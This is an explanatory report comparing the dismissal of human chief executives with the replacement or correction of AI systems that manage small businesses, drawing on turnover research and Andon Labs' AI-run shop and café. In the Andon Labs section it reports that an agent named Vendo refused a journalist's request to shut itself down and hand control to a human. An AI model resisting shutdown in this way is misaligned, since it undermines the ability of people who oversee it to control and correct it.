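# Dismissing Chief Executives and Replacing AI Managers: How Strong a Lever Owners Have over Poor Performance

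## What removing a manager is for, and who can do it

A chief executive officer (CEO) runs a company from day to day. The CEO settles the budget, picks the senior staff and has the last word on what the company sells and for how much. In a small firm the CEO often owns the business too. In a large one the owners are the shareholders, who may number in the thousands and mostly never meet the management. Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the CEO, sets the CEO's pay and can dismiss the CEO. Shareholders who have lost patience with a CEO usually cannot do the dismissing themselves. They can lean on the directors, vote in different ones, or sell their shares. (Rules differ between countries, and a founder who holds most of the votes may be impossible to shift.)

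Since 2025 a few owners have given the same kind of authority to AI managers, which are AI systems with continuing authority over a business's prices, spending, suppliers or staff. In this report, "removal" means either dismissing a person or withdrawing an AI system's authority. Software has no contract and no friends on the board, but we still need to check whether it is easier to control than a person, starting with what owners hope to get from removal.

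The political scientist James Fearon, in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (2012), a chapter first printed in 1999, sets two conditions for calling one party accountable to another. Both parties must understand that the first has a duty to act on the second's behalf, and the second must have some power, under formal or informal rules, to punish or reward the first for how it does so. Economists call the first party the agent and the second the principal. By Fearon's definition, CEOs are accountable to boards, and boards to stockholders.

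Principals need that power because agents have interests of their own. A CEO who works weekends bears all of the fatigue but gets only a small part of the extra profit. A CEO may want to buy a rival because running a bigger company brings more pay and prestige, even if the purchase loses money for the shareholders. The CEO also knows far more about the business than directors who meet a few times a year, and so can hide bad news for a while. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt describes these as problems of information, authority and loyalty, and argues that they also arise with AI systems that act for people.

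An AI manager can do the same damage as a self-interested human manager when its instructions don't fully state what the owner wants. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The order doesn't say which methods the user would accept, when the agent should stop and ask, or whether it may pass work on to other agents. Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement), which include removal, will work as well on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret and that act very fast and on a very large scale. Kolt argued from law and economic theory when agents that booked restaurants through a web browser were new, so the doubt needs to be checked against evidence.

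### Sanction and selection

The subtitle of Fearon's chapter, "Selecting Good Types versus Sanctioning Poor Performance", names two benefits a principal can get from the power to replace an agent. The sanction effect is better behaviour now, because the manager expects bad results to lead to removal. The selection effect is better results later, because the owner has replaced a worse manager with a better one. One dismissal can produce both effects, so they are easy to confuse, but a board can also get one without the other.

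At each of two invented companies, a bakery chain and a ferry line, a good year earns the owners $10 million more than a bad year, and changing the CEO costs $2 million in severance, search fees and lost time.

At the bakery chain all the available managers are equally able, and all of them would rather coast. A CEO who works hard has an 80% chance of a good year, and a CEO who coasts has a 40% chance. Suppose the board lets it be known that a bad year means dismissal, and the CEO values the job enough to work for it. The chance of a good year goes up by 40 percentage points, which is worth $4 million a year on average. One year in five will turn out badly anyway, and then the board spends $2 million to swap the CEO for someone exactly the same. Spread over the years, that comes to $0.4 million a year, so the policy is still well worth having. But the swap itself gains the owners nothing.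 All of the benefit came earlier, from the CEO's expectation of it. (This leaves the board with an awkward temptation. Once the bad year is over, the cheapest course is to let the CEO stay, and a CEO who sees that coming has no reason to work.)

At the ferry line, every CEO works as hard as they can regardless of what the board threatens, so threats have no effect. Half of CEOs are able and have an 80% chance of a good year, and the other half are weak and have a 40% chance. Nobody can tell which is which in advance, but a bad year is evidence of weakness. Among a hundred new CEOs, about ten of the fifty able ones and thirty of the fifty weak ones will have a bad first year. A CEO who has just had a bad year therefore has a 10 in 40, or 25%, chance of being able, compared with 50% for a newcomer. So the chance of a good year is 50% under the present CEO and 60% under a newcomer. Replacing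 the CEO is worth $1 million a year and takes two years to pay for itself.

This distinction matters a good deal if AI managers run both companies. The bakery gains only if its manager anticipates removal and acts differently because of it, and experiments are needed to find out whether any AI system does so. For the ferry line to gain, candidates need only differ in ways that show in their results.

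Real boards face some mixture of the two companies' situations and do not know the proportions. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) worked out what happens in the long run when both effects operate together. They write about voters and politicians, but a board firing a CEO is one of their examples. In their model, some agents always work, while others are opportunists who like holding office and dislike effort. The principal sees results but never effort, and its only decision each period is whether to keep the incumbent or draw a new agent from the pool.

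If agents are patient and don't much mind effort, and results track effort closely, the threat of replacement can keep even opportunists working in every period. But the same conditions allow a second equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing), in which some slacking continues forever. In this equilibrium, principals sometimes replace incumbents with good records because they expect an established opportunist to slack more than a new one would. Surprisingly, the outcome is more certain when the threat is too weak to keep opportunists working all the time. When they slack, the principal eventually identifies them from their results, and in every equilibrium the principal ends up with a good agent and keeps that agent permanently.

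An opportunist who works every year under threat of dismissal produces the same results as a manager who would have worked anyway, so if the threat works completely, the owner cannot tell which kind of manager they have hired. It is debatable how far this applies to companies, because the principals in the model look only one period ahead and cannot use pay as an incentive, while boards routinely do. The model also assumes that the pool contains some good agents; without them, replacing a manager cannot bring in a good one.

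### What an AI manager consists of

A board that dismisses a CEO loses that person's skill and knowledge of the company along with their bad habits. An AI manager consists of a model, a set of instructions, some tools and a memory, and an owner can often change one of these without changing the rest.

Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI systems in charge of small real businesses, supplies the best-known examples. It began with vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported seven in the offices of AI and related companies. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people restocked the machines. In April 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an agent called Luna, and a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona.

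The model is the trained network that reads text and produces the next decision. Andon Labs uses models made by other companies. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening. Mona runs on Google's Gemini. As the suppliers, Anthropic and Google train the models and decide which versions remain available.

The model receives its instructions in ordinary prose, along with its task. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona's short instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details. In an earlier trial with an office shop, Anthropic changed the business strategy by typing a sentence telling its agent that it need not stick to the usual snacks and drinks.

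The tools turn text into action. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists a bank account, purchasing, stock and sales data, email, a phone system, the website, and hiring and scheduling. There may also be several agents behind one name. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a lead agent that works as a "mechanical CEO", with sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics.

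Much of the trouble has come from memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and it loses whatever falls outside the window unless another part of the system has stored it and feeds it back. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed this to the context window, because the system had no record of an old order once it had dropped out of the window. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna similarly wrote a staff policy and later had no record of it.

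A business that uses an AI manager can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, cancel its bank card, keep a better order book and feed it to the model, or switch to another model. It usually cannot alter the model itself. That takes retraining, which means changing a model's behaviour by further training, and the change affects every business that uses the new version. However, some developers publish models that anyone can download and retrain, and some suppliers sell customers a limited form of retraining. Rollback, the return to an earlier version, also depends partly on the supplier. A business can restore earlier instructions whenever it likes, but it can return to an earlier model only while the supplier still offers it. The supplier can also retire a version that the owner is happy with, a power that outside firms rarely have over a company's CEO.

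There may also be another company between the owner and the model's supplier. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, a platform where other people can hand a business over to its agents. An owner who does that deals with Andon Labs, which deals with the supplier, and the owner can adjust only what the platform allows.

The question "should the manager go?" is therefore less definite for an AI system than for a person. If a short memory led to the gloves, an order book might fix the fault, while a new model with the same short memory might repeat it. Finding the faulty part is harder when several are changed at once. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the office shop did better in its second phase, after its operators had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles. Because they made these changes together, nobody can say which one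 caused the improvement.

### A shop and a café at the end of 2026

Luna "effectively acts as the chief executive officer" of Andon Market, in the words of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), choosing the products and setting the prices. Andon Labs took a three-year lease and gave the agent $100,000. By mid-September $60,000 was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who read that figure off the shop's own screens, found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, and noted that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the AI. (Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text, so a manager that reads and writes all day runs up a bill all day.)

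The café had a budget of $21,000. By 12 May, about four weeks after opening, it had spent more than $16,000 of that and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Andon Labs hoped that set-up costs explained the gap, but that explanation has become less convincing. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported in November that most days bring fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days the token bill equals or exceeds the takings. Newer models may not solve the problem. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reported in December that all 15 businesses in a short Andon Labs test of three leading models also lost money.

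An ordinary owner would be thinking about removal by now, but the losses alone do not show that the managers have done badly. No person has run the same shop on the same street with the same money for comparison. Andon Labs is also running experiments, so it may put up with losses that a shopkeeper could not. It is also unclear how much of the managing Luna does. Andon Labs speaks of businesses without human decision-makers, while the SFGate reporter complained that people still have to approve what Luna decides. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna gave warnings to a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts and recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the case and carried it out, although headlines in August announced that Luna had fired the worker.

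Andon Labs can remove Luna on its own. It signed the lease, put up the money and formally employs the shop's workers, so it acts as both owner and board and does not have to persuade separate directors or win a shareholder vote. It does not need the agent's consent either, because whoever holds the accounts and passwords can withdraw the agent's access to them. Before a conference in June, a *Fortune* journalist asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and Vendo refused. That is weak evidence about owners' control, because the journalist was in the position of a customer, who has no authority to dismiss a shop's manager.

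### Seven questions for comparing the two levers

Dismissing a CEO differs so much from replacing or correcting an AI manager that a single verdict on which is the stronger lever would leave out most of what an owner needs to know. The comparison can be split into seven narrower questions, each of which can have a different answer.

1. How fast can the owner act, from the first bad result to the day the old manager loses control?
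2. What does the change cost, counting the knowledge of the business that goes with the old manager and the work of settling in a new one?
3. Can the owner undo it? Dismissed CEOs seldom come back, and an old model comes back only if its supplier still offers it.
4. How well can the owner separate bad luck from fault? One bad year at the ferry line left a one-in-four chance that the CEO was able.
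5. How good is the substitute? Selection gains nothing if the next candidate has the same weakness.
6. Does the prospect of removal change what the manager does beforehand?
7. What stays unseen, because a manager can produce good results by means, or for ends, that the owner would never have accepted?

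## Measuring how often poor results cost a chief executive the job

On 19 November 2026 the board of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, voted unanimously to remove its chief executive, Anne O'Connor. The Dublin Channel's *HSE board removes chief executive after review* summarises the statement the board published five days later. The board had agreed objectives with O'Connor after her appointment in March, tracked her progress through committee oversight and performance reports, and held formal reviews in June and October. It attributed the decision to her performance and leadership over almost eight months rather than to any single incident.

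The procedure was orderly on paper, but O'Connor objected to the "abrupt and precipitous manner" of the sacking, as O'Loughlin reported in *HSE has invited sacked CEO Anne O'Connor to mediation talks* (2026), and by 26 November the dispute had reached the High Court. On 1 December, after mediation, the board repeated that it had acted unanimously and in good faith, but it accepted that the manner of the dismissal was unfair and apologised, according to Quilty's *HSE issue apology to Anne O'Connor over the manner of her termination* (2026). The same day, the health minister called the manner of the removal "flawed" and accepted the resignation of the board's chair, according to the Connaught Telegraph's *Health Minister says she "should have sought more clarity"* (2026). An early report, The Irish Times' *Anne O'Connor expected to receive settlement up to €700,000 from HSE* (2026), put the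 expected settlement at up to €700,000.

Two days later the same newspaper reported, in *HSE accelerated O’Connor’s sacking over Cork hospital row* (2026), that a dispute over one hospital had hastened the decision. This seems to conflict with the board's statement about no single incident. Both could be true if months of dissatisfaction led to O'Connor's dismissal and the Cork dispute only affected its timing.

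A researcher could easily classify O'Connor's departure as a dismissal. It is harder to establish whether the board dismissed her for poor results, even though it had a legal duty to give her its reasons.

### Telling a dismissal from a retirement

Companies usually disclose less. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, point out that firms need not reveal the true reason for a CEO's exit, and that the board and the CEO usually both want the exit to look voluntary. Researchers therefore infer the reason from press reports, the CEO's age and the length of notice. The most widely used procedure comes from a 1997 paper by the finance scholar Robert Parrino. Jenter and Lewellen apply it in three steps.

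1. Search the press. If reports describe a firing, an ousting, or an exit under pressure or over policy differences, the departure counts as forced.
2. Look again at all the other departures of CEOs under 60. A departure counts as forced if the stated reason is something other than death, poor health or a new job. A retirement counts as forced if the company announced it less than six months ahead.
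3. Recheck the cases from step 2. A departure goes back to voluntary if the press gives a convincing personal or business reason that has nothing to do with the firm's activities, or if the CEO stays on as chair of the board.

Suppose two CEOs, aged 58 and 61, each leave after three years of very poor results. In both cases the directors privately pressed the CEO to leave, and the company then announced a retirement with three weeks' notice. The procedure labels the 58-year-old's departure forced and the 61-year-old's voluntary. It would also miss the forced exit of a 55-year-old whom the board pressed to step down and become chair. Jenter and Lewellen note that researchers with access to board minutes have found forced exits that could not be identified from public information.

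Jenter and Lewellen ran the procedure on American listed companies from the early 1990s to 2010. In 20,435 CEO-years (one CEO in office for one year), they found 619 forced departures and 1,941 voluntary ones. Companies therefore forced out about 3% of CEOs a year, in line with the 2 to 3% that writers usually cite. Earlier studies had labelled between 13% and 21% of all departures as forced.

Results do affect these rates, though only modestly. In earlier studies, a CEO in the worst-performing tenth of companies was 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to suffer a forced departure in a given year than one in the best-performing tenth. From numbers like these the economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy concluded in 1990 that dismissal was not an important source of incentives for CEOs. Other economists saw evidence of entrenchment, which means whatever makes a board keep a manager whom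 the shareholders would gain from removing. (A board may also keep a weak CEO because a change costs too much.)

Both readings assume that the labels are about right. But "voluntary" departures are also more common when performance is poor. Each year, 13.7% of CEOs in the bottom 5% by performance leave in a way that the procedure classifies as voluntary, compared with 6.8% in the top 5%. Ordinary retirements and illnesses should not double when the share price has done badly. The pattern is clearest among CEOs aged 60 or over, who are almost never recorded as forced out at any level of performance but leave considerably more often when results are poor.

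### Estimating the share without sorting the cases

Jenter and Lewellen measure performance-induced turnover, which they define as turnover that would not have occurred had performance been good, whoever made the decision. This means they don't have to judge individual departures. The definition includes a CEO who resigns because of two bad years, but excludes a successful CEO who loses the job over a personal scandal, although most people would call that a firing.

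The estimate uses the CEO departure rate at the best-performing companies as a baseline for every company. CEOs at these companies still leave because they age, fall ill or get bored, but presumably poor results have little to do with it. If CEOs at worse-performing companies leave more often, the method attributes the excess to performance.

The data cover 2,977 companies, 23,399 CEO-years and 2,727 departures between 1993 and 2011. Performance is the company's share return minus the average return in its industry, usually over three years, divided by how much the return normally varies. Subtracting the industry average is meant to remove shared bad luck, though boards may or may not make the same adjustment. After allowing for company size, dividends, age and tenure, the departure rate is 7.69% a year in the best-performing tenth and 18.73% in the worst.

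The excess is about 11 percentage points, but a small correction is needed, because some CEOs of failing companies would have retired that year anyway. Of 1,000 CEOs in the worst tenth, about 77 would have left whatever happened, which leaves 923 whom only poor results could remove. About 110 of those 923 went, or 12%. As a formula:

performance-induced rate = (total rate − baseline rate) ÷ (1 − baseline rate)

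Performance-induced departures average 4.4% of CEOs a year across all levels of performance. The total departure rate is 11.7%, so they make up 38% of all departures.

That figure is probably too low, because the method assumes that no CEO in the top tenth of performance loses the job over poor results. A company in the 91st percentile might have kept its CEO if it had reached the 99th. Jenter and Lewellen therefore fit a second model, in which some departures are unrelated to performance and the rate of the others falls smoothly towards zero as performance improves. The model uses the slope of the departure rate among good performers to estimate how much of their turnover is performance-induced. This gives performance-induced turnover of 2.1% a year at the 95th percentile and 13.3% at the 5th. The average is 6.4% a year, or 55% of all departures. When Jenter and Lewellen tested both methods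 on simulated data with a known answer, the second came very close and the first was slightly low.

The estimate ranges from 38 to 55% depending on the baseline, and several things could distort it. Rivals may hire away some of the most successful CEOs, which would raise the departure rate among top performers and make the estimate too low. It would also be too low if investors expected a board to replace a failing CEO, because the share price would recover before the departure and make the earlier results look better than they were. Illness could make the estimate too high. If a CEO's serious illness causes both the poor results and the departure, Jenter and Lewellen's measure still counts the departure as performance-induced. But illness would have to be very common among CEOs of failing companies to explain an excess of 11 percentage points.

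To compare the new measure with the old labels, they calculated the probability that performance had induced each departure and counted those above 50%. This included 82% of the departures labelled forced and 41% of those labelled voluntary. If these shares hold for the 619 forced and 1,941 voluntary departures above, roughly 500 of the CEOs who probably left because of poor results were labelled forced and roughly 800 were labelled voluntary. The voluntary group is larger because voluntary departures are about three times as common.

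The old labels also gave a misleading picture of which CEOs are safe. Forced turnover falls from 4.6% in a CEO's second year to 1.0% from the seventeenth year on, which researchers had read as growing entrenchment. But long-serving CEOs are mostly older, and the procedure seldom labels an older CEO's exit as forced. Performance-induced turnover falls far less, from 7.0% to 5.3%. It is also similar for founders and other CEOs, although founders have fewer departures labelled forced. In a short summary of the work, Jenter and Lewellen conclude that entrenchment is limited, and suggest that the threat of removal does a good deal to motivate CEOs. Counts of departures directly support the first conclusion, but they don't show how CEOs behave before any removal, which is the evidence the second needs.

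Jenter and Lewellen also studied misconduct, following 412 CEOs who were in office during accounting irregularities, securities lawsuits and similar affairs. In the year the misconduct ended and the year after, these CEOs had about a 16.5% probability of a performance-induced departure, compared with 6.2% for CEOs without such an affair. At very high levels of performance, Jenter and Lewellen found no significant increase in departures, and they infer that boards will forgive misconduct if results are good enough. This finding is only suggestive, since there cannot have been many such cases, given that the implicated CEOs who left had poor share returns on average.

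### How much a few years of results can reveal

After a bad year, a board has to decide how much to blame the CEO. In the standard model in this literature, each CEO has a fixed level of ability that the board cannot see, and each year's result equals that ability plus luck, which averages out to zero over time. The board starts with an estimate of the CEO's ability based on what it knows about CEOs in general, revises the estimate after every result, and dismisses the CEO when it falls below some threshold.

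Let A be the variance of ability, a measure of how much CEOs differ from one another. Let E be the variance of yearly luck. After n years, the board should multiply the CEO's average result by

n·A ÷ (n·A + E)

and take the answer as its estimate of ability, with the average CEO at zero. When luck is small compared with the differences between CEOs, the weight is close to 1 and the board can take results at face value. When luck dominates, the weight is close to 0 and the board should assume that it has an ordinary CEO until it has seen many more results.

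Suppose that A is 4 and E is 16. In percentage points of return relative to the industry, a typical CEO is then about 2 points better or worse than average, while luck typically moves a year's result by 4 points. (These numbers are invented.)

| Years in office | Weight on the average result | Weight on each single year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

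If a company trails its industry by 5 points in the CEO's first year, the board's estimate is −1. If it trails by 5 points every year, the estimate reaches −2.5 after four years. A board that dismisses at −2 would wait until the end of the third year, even though the results were equally bad in the first. On the same numbers, eight months of results would get a weight of about 0.14. The HSE board could reply that it had much more to go on than results, including two formal reviews and regular contact with its chief executive.

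The last column of the table contains two testable predictions. Whenever a board judges its chief executive, each past year's results should count equally, because a result from five years ago is as informative about a fixed ability as last year's. Each new result should also matter less the longer the chief executive has served, because the board already has a good idea of that person's ability.

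Jenter and Lewellen tested both predictions, and neither held. Performance three years before the departure had about a third of the influence of performance one year before, and performance from four years back had almost none. The link between recent results and departure showed little or no decline over at least the first ten years in office, whereas in the table it falls by almost two-thirds. A bad tenth year after nine good ones endangered a CEO's job about as much as a bad second year endangered a newcomer's. The same patterns appeared when the researchers used the older classification of forced departures, so CEOs who left voluntarily cannot be the whole explanation.

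If ability were fixed, the second result would mean that boards learn so slowly that after a decade they still cannot tell how good their CEO is. Jenter and Lewellen think a model in which ability changes may fit better. They use "ability" broadly, to include the match between a CEO and a company. A CEO who was excellent at opening shops may be the wrong person once customers have moved online. If the match can change every year, old results become less informative, so a sensible board keeps monitoring performance.

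With A at 4 and E at 16, the first year's result reduces the board's uncertainty about the CEO from 4 to 3.2. A yearly shift in ability with a variance of 0.8 would raise it back to 4, so the board would never become surer and every new result would have a weight of 0.20, which matches the second finding. But an old result would then lose only 20% of its influence each year, while in the data it loses more than 40%. To match both findings, ability would have to change much more, and it is not obvious that people or companies change so fast.

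Boards may give recent results more weight than older ones for other reasons. A board may care more about keeping the CEO working hard than about judging the CEO's ability, like the board of the bakery chain in the earlier example. Punishing poor recent results could then be the right policy even if the board learned nothing from them. Boards also have private information. A CEO who survived a terrible year three years ago probably did so because the directors had seen something reassuring, which would make that year look unimportant in the data. But private information should help a board make up its mind sooner, so it cannot explain why boards stay so sensitive to new results. Directors may also simply give too much weight to the latest figures, and departure records alone cannot distinguish that mistake from a sensible response to a changing industry.

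### The record count of 2025

More recent figures come mostly from recruiters, who count every departure. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* reports that 234 CEOs left companies in the world's leading share indices in 2025, a record that was 16% higher than the 2024 figure and 21% above the eight-year average. The number who left after 30 to 36 months rose by 79%, which the firm thinks could mean that boards are deciding sooner. In the first half of 2026, 101 CEOs left, a pace of about 200 a year.

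It is tempting to read the record as a sign that boards have become stricter and the 2026 figure as a sign that they have relaxed. Neither follows. The total includes CEOs who retired on schedule, died, fell ill or took a better job, along with those whom a board dismissed. In Germany, where CEOs serve fixed terms, departures from the DAX index rose from three to eight, and Russell Reynolds Associates call the relatively high figure partly a coincidence of when those terms ended. In the technology sector departures halved, from 40 to 20. Good results could explain that, but a member of the firm says that many boards were reluctant to change CEOs in the middle of an investment boom, in which case some weak CEOs will have kept their jobs. (The firm earns fees for finding new CEOs, so it has some interest in the idea that turnover is here to stay.)

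In the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, 58 CEOs left in 2024 and 59 in 2025, or close to 12% a year. Jenter and Lewellen found an average of 11.7% for 1993 to 2011, in a sample that also included smaller companies. So even in a record year, the largest American companies lost their CEOs at about the rate that was normal a generation ago.

A closer measure of discipline is the number of CEOs who resigned within a year of a campaign by activist investors, who buy a stake in a company to press for changes. Barclays counted 24 such resignations in 2023, 27 in 2024 and a record 32 in 2025, according to Russell Reynolds Associates. But activists tend to pick companies that are already doing badly, and some of those CEOs would have left anyway. To find out whether boards have become stricter, researchers would have to repeat Jenter and Lewellen's comparison on recent data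 and check whether the gap in departure rates between failing and thriving companies has widened.

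## Separating a chief executive's failure from an industry's bad year

Jenter and Lewellen subtracted the industry average before comparing chief executives' results. Boards don't have to do the same, and a board that looks only at its own company's figures may dismiss a good CEO because a rise in steel prices hurt the whole industry.

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the standard rule for such cases, the informativeness principle, in 1979. The Zurich researcher Raphael Flepp applies it to boards in *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), saying they should use every signal that carries information about the CEO's quality and ignore the rest. Some of those signals are outside the CEO's control. A board needs a rival's profits, for example, to work out how much of its own company's result came from conditions that both companies faced.

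Relative performance evaluation puts the principle into practice. In its simplest form the board subtracts the industry's average result from the company's. An invented furniture retailer, with the same CEO throughout, might have these two years:

| Year | Industry's return | Retailer's return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing slump | −20% | −15% | +5 points |
| Housing boom | +25% | +12% | −13 points |

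Once the board subtracts the industry's performance from the company's, it should worry about its CEO after the boom and congratulate the CEO after the slump. It would do the opposite if it looked only at the raw figures.

The average of a few rivals is only a rough measure of what happened to the industry, because it also contains those rivals' own luck. Jenter and Kanaan (2006), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, use a model in which each company's result is the sum of its CEO's ability, its own luck and a shock that hits every company equally. Let A and E again be the variances of ability and of yearly luck, let S be the variance of the shared shock, and let m be the number of rivals. The share of the rivals' average that the board should subtract is

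m·S ÷ (m·S + A + E)

If A is 4 and E is 16, as before, and S is 20, a board with one rival for comparison should subtract half of that rival's result. Subtracting all of it would blame the CEO for the rival's good luck. With nine rivals, the board should subtract 90% of their average result. The comparison also makes each year's result more useful, so the board should give a single year a weight of about 0.18 with nine rivals, up from 0.10 with none.

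If boards separate a CEO's failure from an industry's bad year, they should dismiss no more CEOs in a slump than in a boom. A slump lowers results across the industry, but it does not by itself put more companies far behind their rivals.

### More dismissals when the whole industry does badly

Jenter and Kanaan tested that prediction in the published version of *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), using 3,365 CEO departures from 3,042 American companies between 1993 and 2009. They used Parrino's procedure to classify 875 of the departures as forced and 2,490 as voluntary.

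They used a two-stage regression rather than simply subtracting the industry's return, because companies don't all move one for one with their industries.

The first stage estimates how company returns move with industry returns, then uses that estimate to split each company's return into an industry part and a firm part. In Jenter and Kanaan's *Internet Appendix for "CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation"* (2014), companies with less than 1% of their industry's market value had an average return of 5% plus 0.89 times the industry's return. If an industry lost 20%, the expected return for such a company was about −13%. If the company actually lost 30%, the industry part is −13% and the firm part is −17%. The firm part still includes a lot of luck, such as a warehouse fire or a lawsuit, because the method removes only what the company shared with its industry.

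The second stage uses both parts to predict forced turnover. If boards filtered out industry performance completely, the industry part would have no effect on dismissals. If they made no allowance for it, a one-point drop in the industry part would raise the risk of dismissal as much as a one-point drop in the company's own part.

Boards seem to have removed only part of the industry's influence, between a third and a half depending on the version of the estimate. In the appendix's main estimate, a 10-point fall in the firm part raises the rate of forced turnover by about 29%, and the same fall in the industry part raises it by about 17%. A drop in industry performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the probability of a forced turnover.

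Even a doubled risk of dismissal is small in absolute terms, and most CEOs kept their jobs through bad years of either kind. In the 2006 version, which used a smaller sample ending in 2001, the yearly chance of a forced turnover was 2.1% when industry performance was at the 75th percentile and about 3.3% when it was at the 25th.

In the 2006 version, Jenter and Kanaan also found that market returns had no effect on dismissals when measured by an index dominated by large companies, like the one on the evening news, but did have an effect when every company was given equal weight. Boards may therefore adjust for the benchmarks they see every day and overlook the rest. They seem to have made hardly any adjustment for industry-wide changes in operating profit. In the appendix, a fall in profitability shared with the industry raised a CEO's risk of dismissal about as much as a fall specific to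 the company, although this estimate is less precise than the one for share returns.

If boards fire good CEOs by mistake in slumps, we might expect investors to react worse to those dismissals than to dismissals in good years. Jenter and Kanaan measured the change in share price over the three days around 791 dismissal announcements. When the CEO had trailed the industry, the price fell by an average of 1.6% if the industry was doing poorly and 1.9% if it was doing well. When the CEO had beaten the industry, the falls were 2.5% and 2.9%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

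This result is weak evidence against the idea that boards make costly mistakes in slumps. Investors may make the same mistake as the board, and would then see nothing wrong with the dismissal. Investors can also learn from an announcement that the company is in worse shape than they thought, and their reaction to that news may outweigh their view of the decision.

### Why boards might dismiss more chief executives in a slump

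Jenter and Kanaan largely ruled out two explanations for why boards dismiss more CEOs when their industry does badly. The first is that a CEO in an industry with only a few large companies may have helped cause the slump, for instance by starting a price war. But the effect was still large among companies too small to move their industries. The second is that boards may be punishing CEOs for moving the company into a bad industry. But the results hardly changed when the 2006 version of the paper compared each company with its competitors of five years earlier.

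Four explanations remain, and more than one of them may be true.

**Boards may mistake bad luck for bad management.** Psychologists have found that people give individuals too much credit or blame for outcomes and pay too little attention to circumstances. Voters seem to do this too: governors of American oil states are more likely to win re-election after the oil price has risen. CEOs who have outperformed their competitors can counter this mistake by pointing to the comparison. Underperformers lack that defense, and in a good year they are happy to let the industry's success hide their poor performance. The mistake should therefore hurt mainly underperformers. Consistent with this, Jenter and Kanaan found that industry performance had a large effect on whether underperformers kept their jobs and a small effect for other CEOs.

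Flepp's own study gives more direct evidence that boards respond to luck. It compares CEOs whose companies' share returns for the year were barely above zero with those whose returns were barely below. Nobody can control a share return that precisely, so chance determines which side of zero a company lands on. Yet in about 28,000 company-years between 1993 and 2018, CEOs just above zero were 1.9 percentage points less likely to be dismissed, roughly half the risk of those just below. A similar gap appeared between companies that barely beat the S&P 500 index and those that barely missed it. Over the period, the gap around zero shrank while the gap around the index grew. Boards had apparently learned to compare companies with the market, but then started treating returns just below the market's as a failure.

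A return of −0.5% carries no more information about ability than a return of +0.5%, so it is hard to see how sensible learning could produce these gaps. The gaps show that a meaningless signal can affect dismissals, but not how much of the industry effect comes from the same weakness.

Downturns may reveal more than booms about a CEO's ability. Even a weak CEO can usually run a building firm successfully while house prices are rising, but a slump shows which CEOs kept cash in reserve. If downturns do reveal more, a board that makes no mistakes could still dismiss more CEOs in bad times.

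The effect could be large. Suppose a board removes the industry's average perfectly and dismisses any first-year CEO whose estimated ability falls below −2. With A still at 4 and E at 16, about 1.3% of first-year CEOs fall below that line in an ordinary year. If differences in ability affect performance twice as much in a slump, the board can tell good CEOs from weak ones more easily. Nearly 8% then fall below the line, although the CEOs are no worse than before.

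This explanation predicts that a company's own results will matter more to its CEO's survival during a slump. Jenter and Kanaan found this for the latest year's results but not for the previous year's. Li, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *CEO Turnovers Due to Poor Industry Performances*, found the same pattern in data for 1993 to 2019, with boards giving more weight to firm-specific returns in recessions and to industry returns in booms. They also found that companies' share prices moved about 30% less closely with their industry and the market in recessions, and so carried more information about individual companies. Li and colleagues conclude that boards are largely rational.

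The half of their finding that concerns booms is awkward for that conclusion. A share price that mostly follows the industry is a poor guide to the CEO, but it doesn't follow that the industry's return is a good one. Weak CEOs who shelter behind a rising industry would produce the same pattern. There is also a test that the explanation failed. Boards have most to learn about new CEOs, so a slump should endanger newcomers more than veterans, and Jenter and Kanaan found no sign of this. (That failure would count for more if boards became surer of their CEOs over time, which, as Jenter and Lewellen found, they hardly seem to do.)

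**A changed industry may need a different kind of leader.** The economists Andrea Eisfeldt and Camelia Kuhnen assume that CEOs have fairly fixed strengths. In Kellogg Insight's *Hiring and Firing at the Top* (2011), they divide CEOs roughly into those who are good at growing a business and those who are good at making it efficient. When deregulation or foreign competition changes what an industry needs, many companies find at the same time that they have the wrong kind of CEO, so dismissals rise even if no CEO has done a bad job.

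Their example is Robert Nardelli, who left General Electric to run the hardware chain Home Depot. He cut costs by replacing knowledgeable shop staff and cashiers with automatic checkouts. In Kuhnen's view, Home Depot needed growth rather than cost-cutting. Nardelli left in 2006 after shareholders complained, then ran the carmaker Chrysler, which did need to cut costs.

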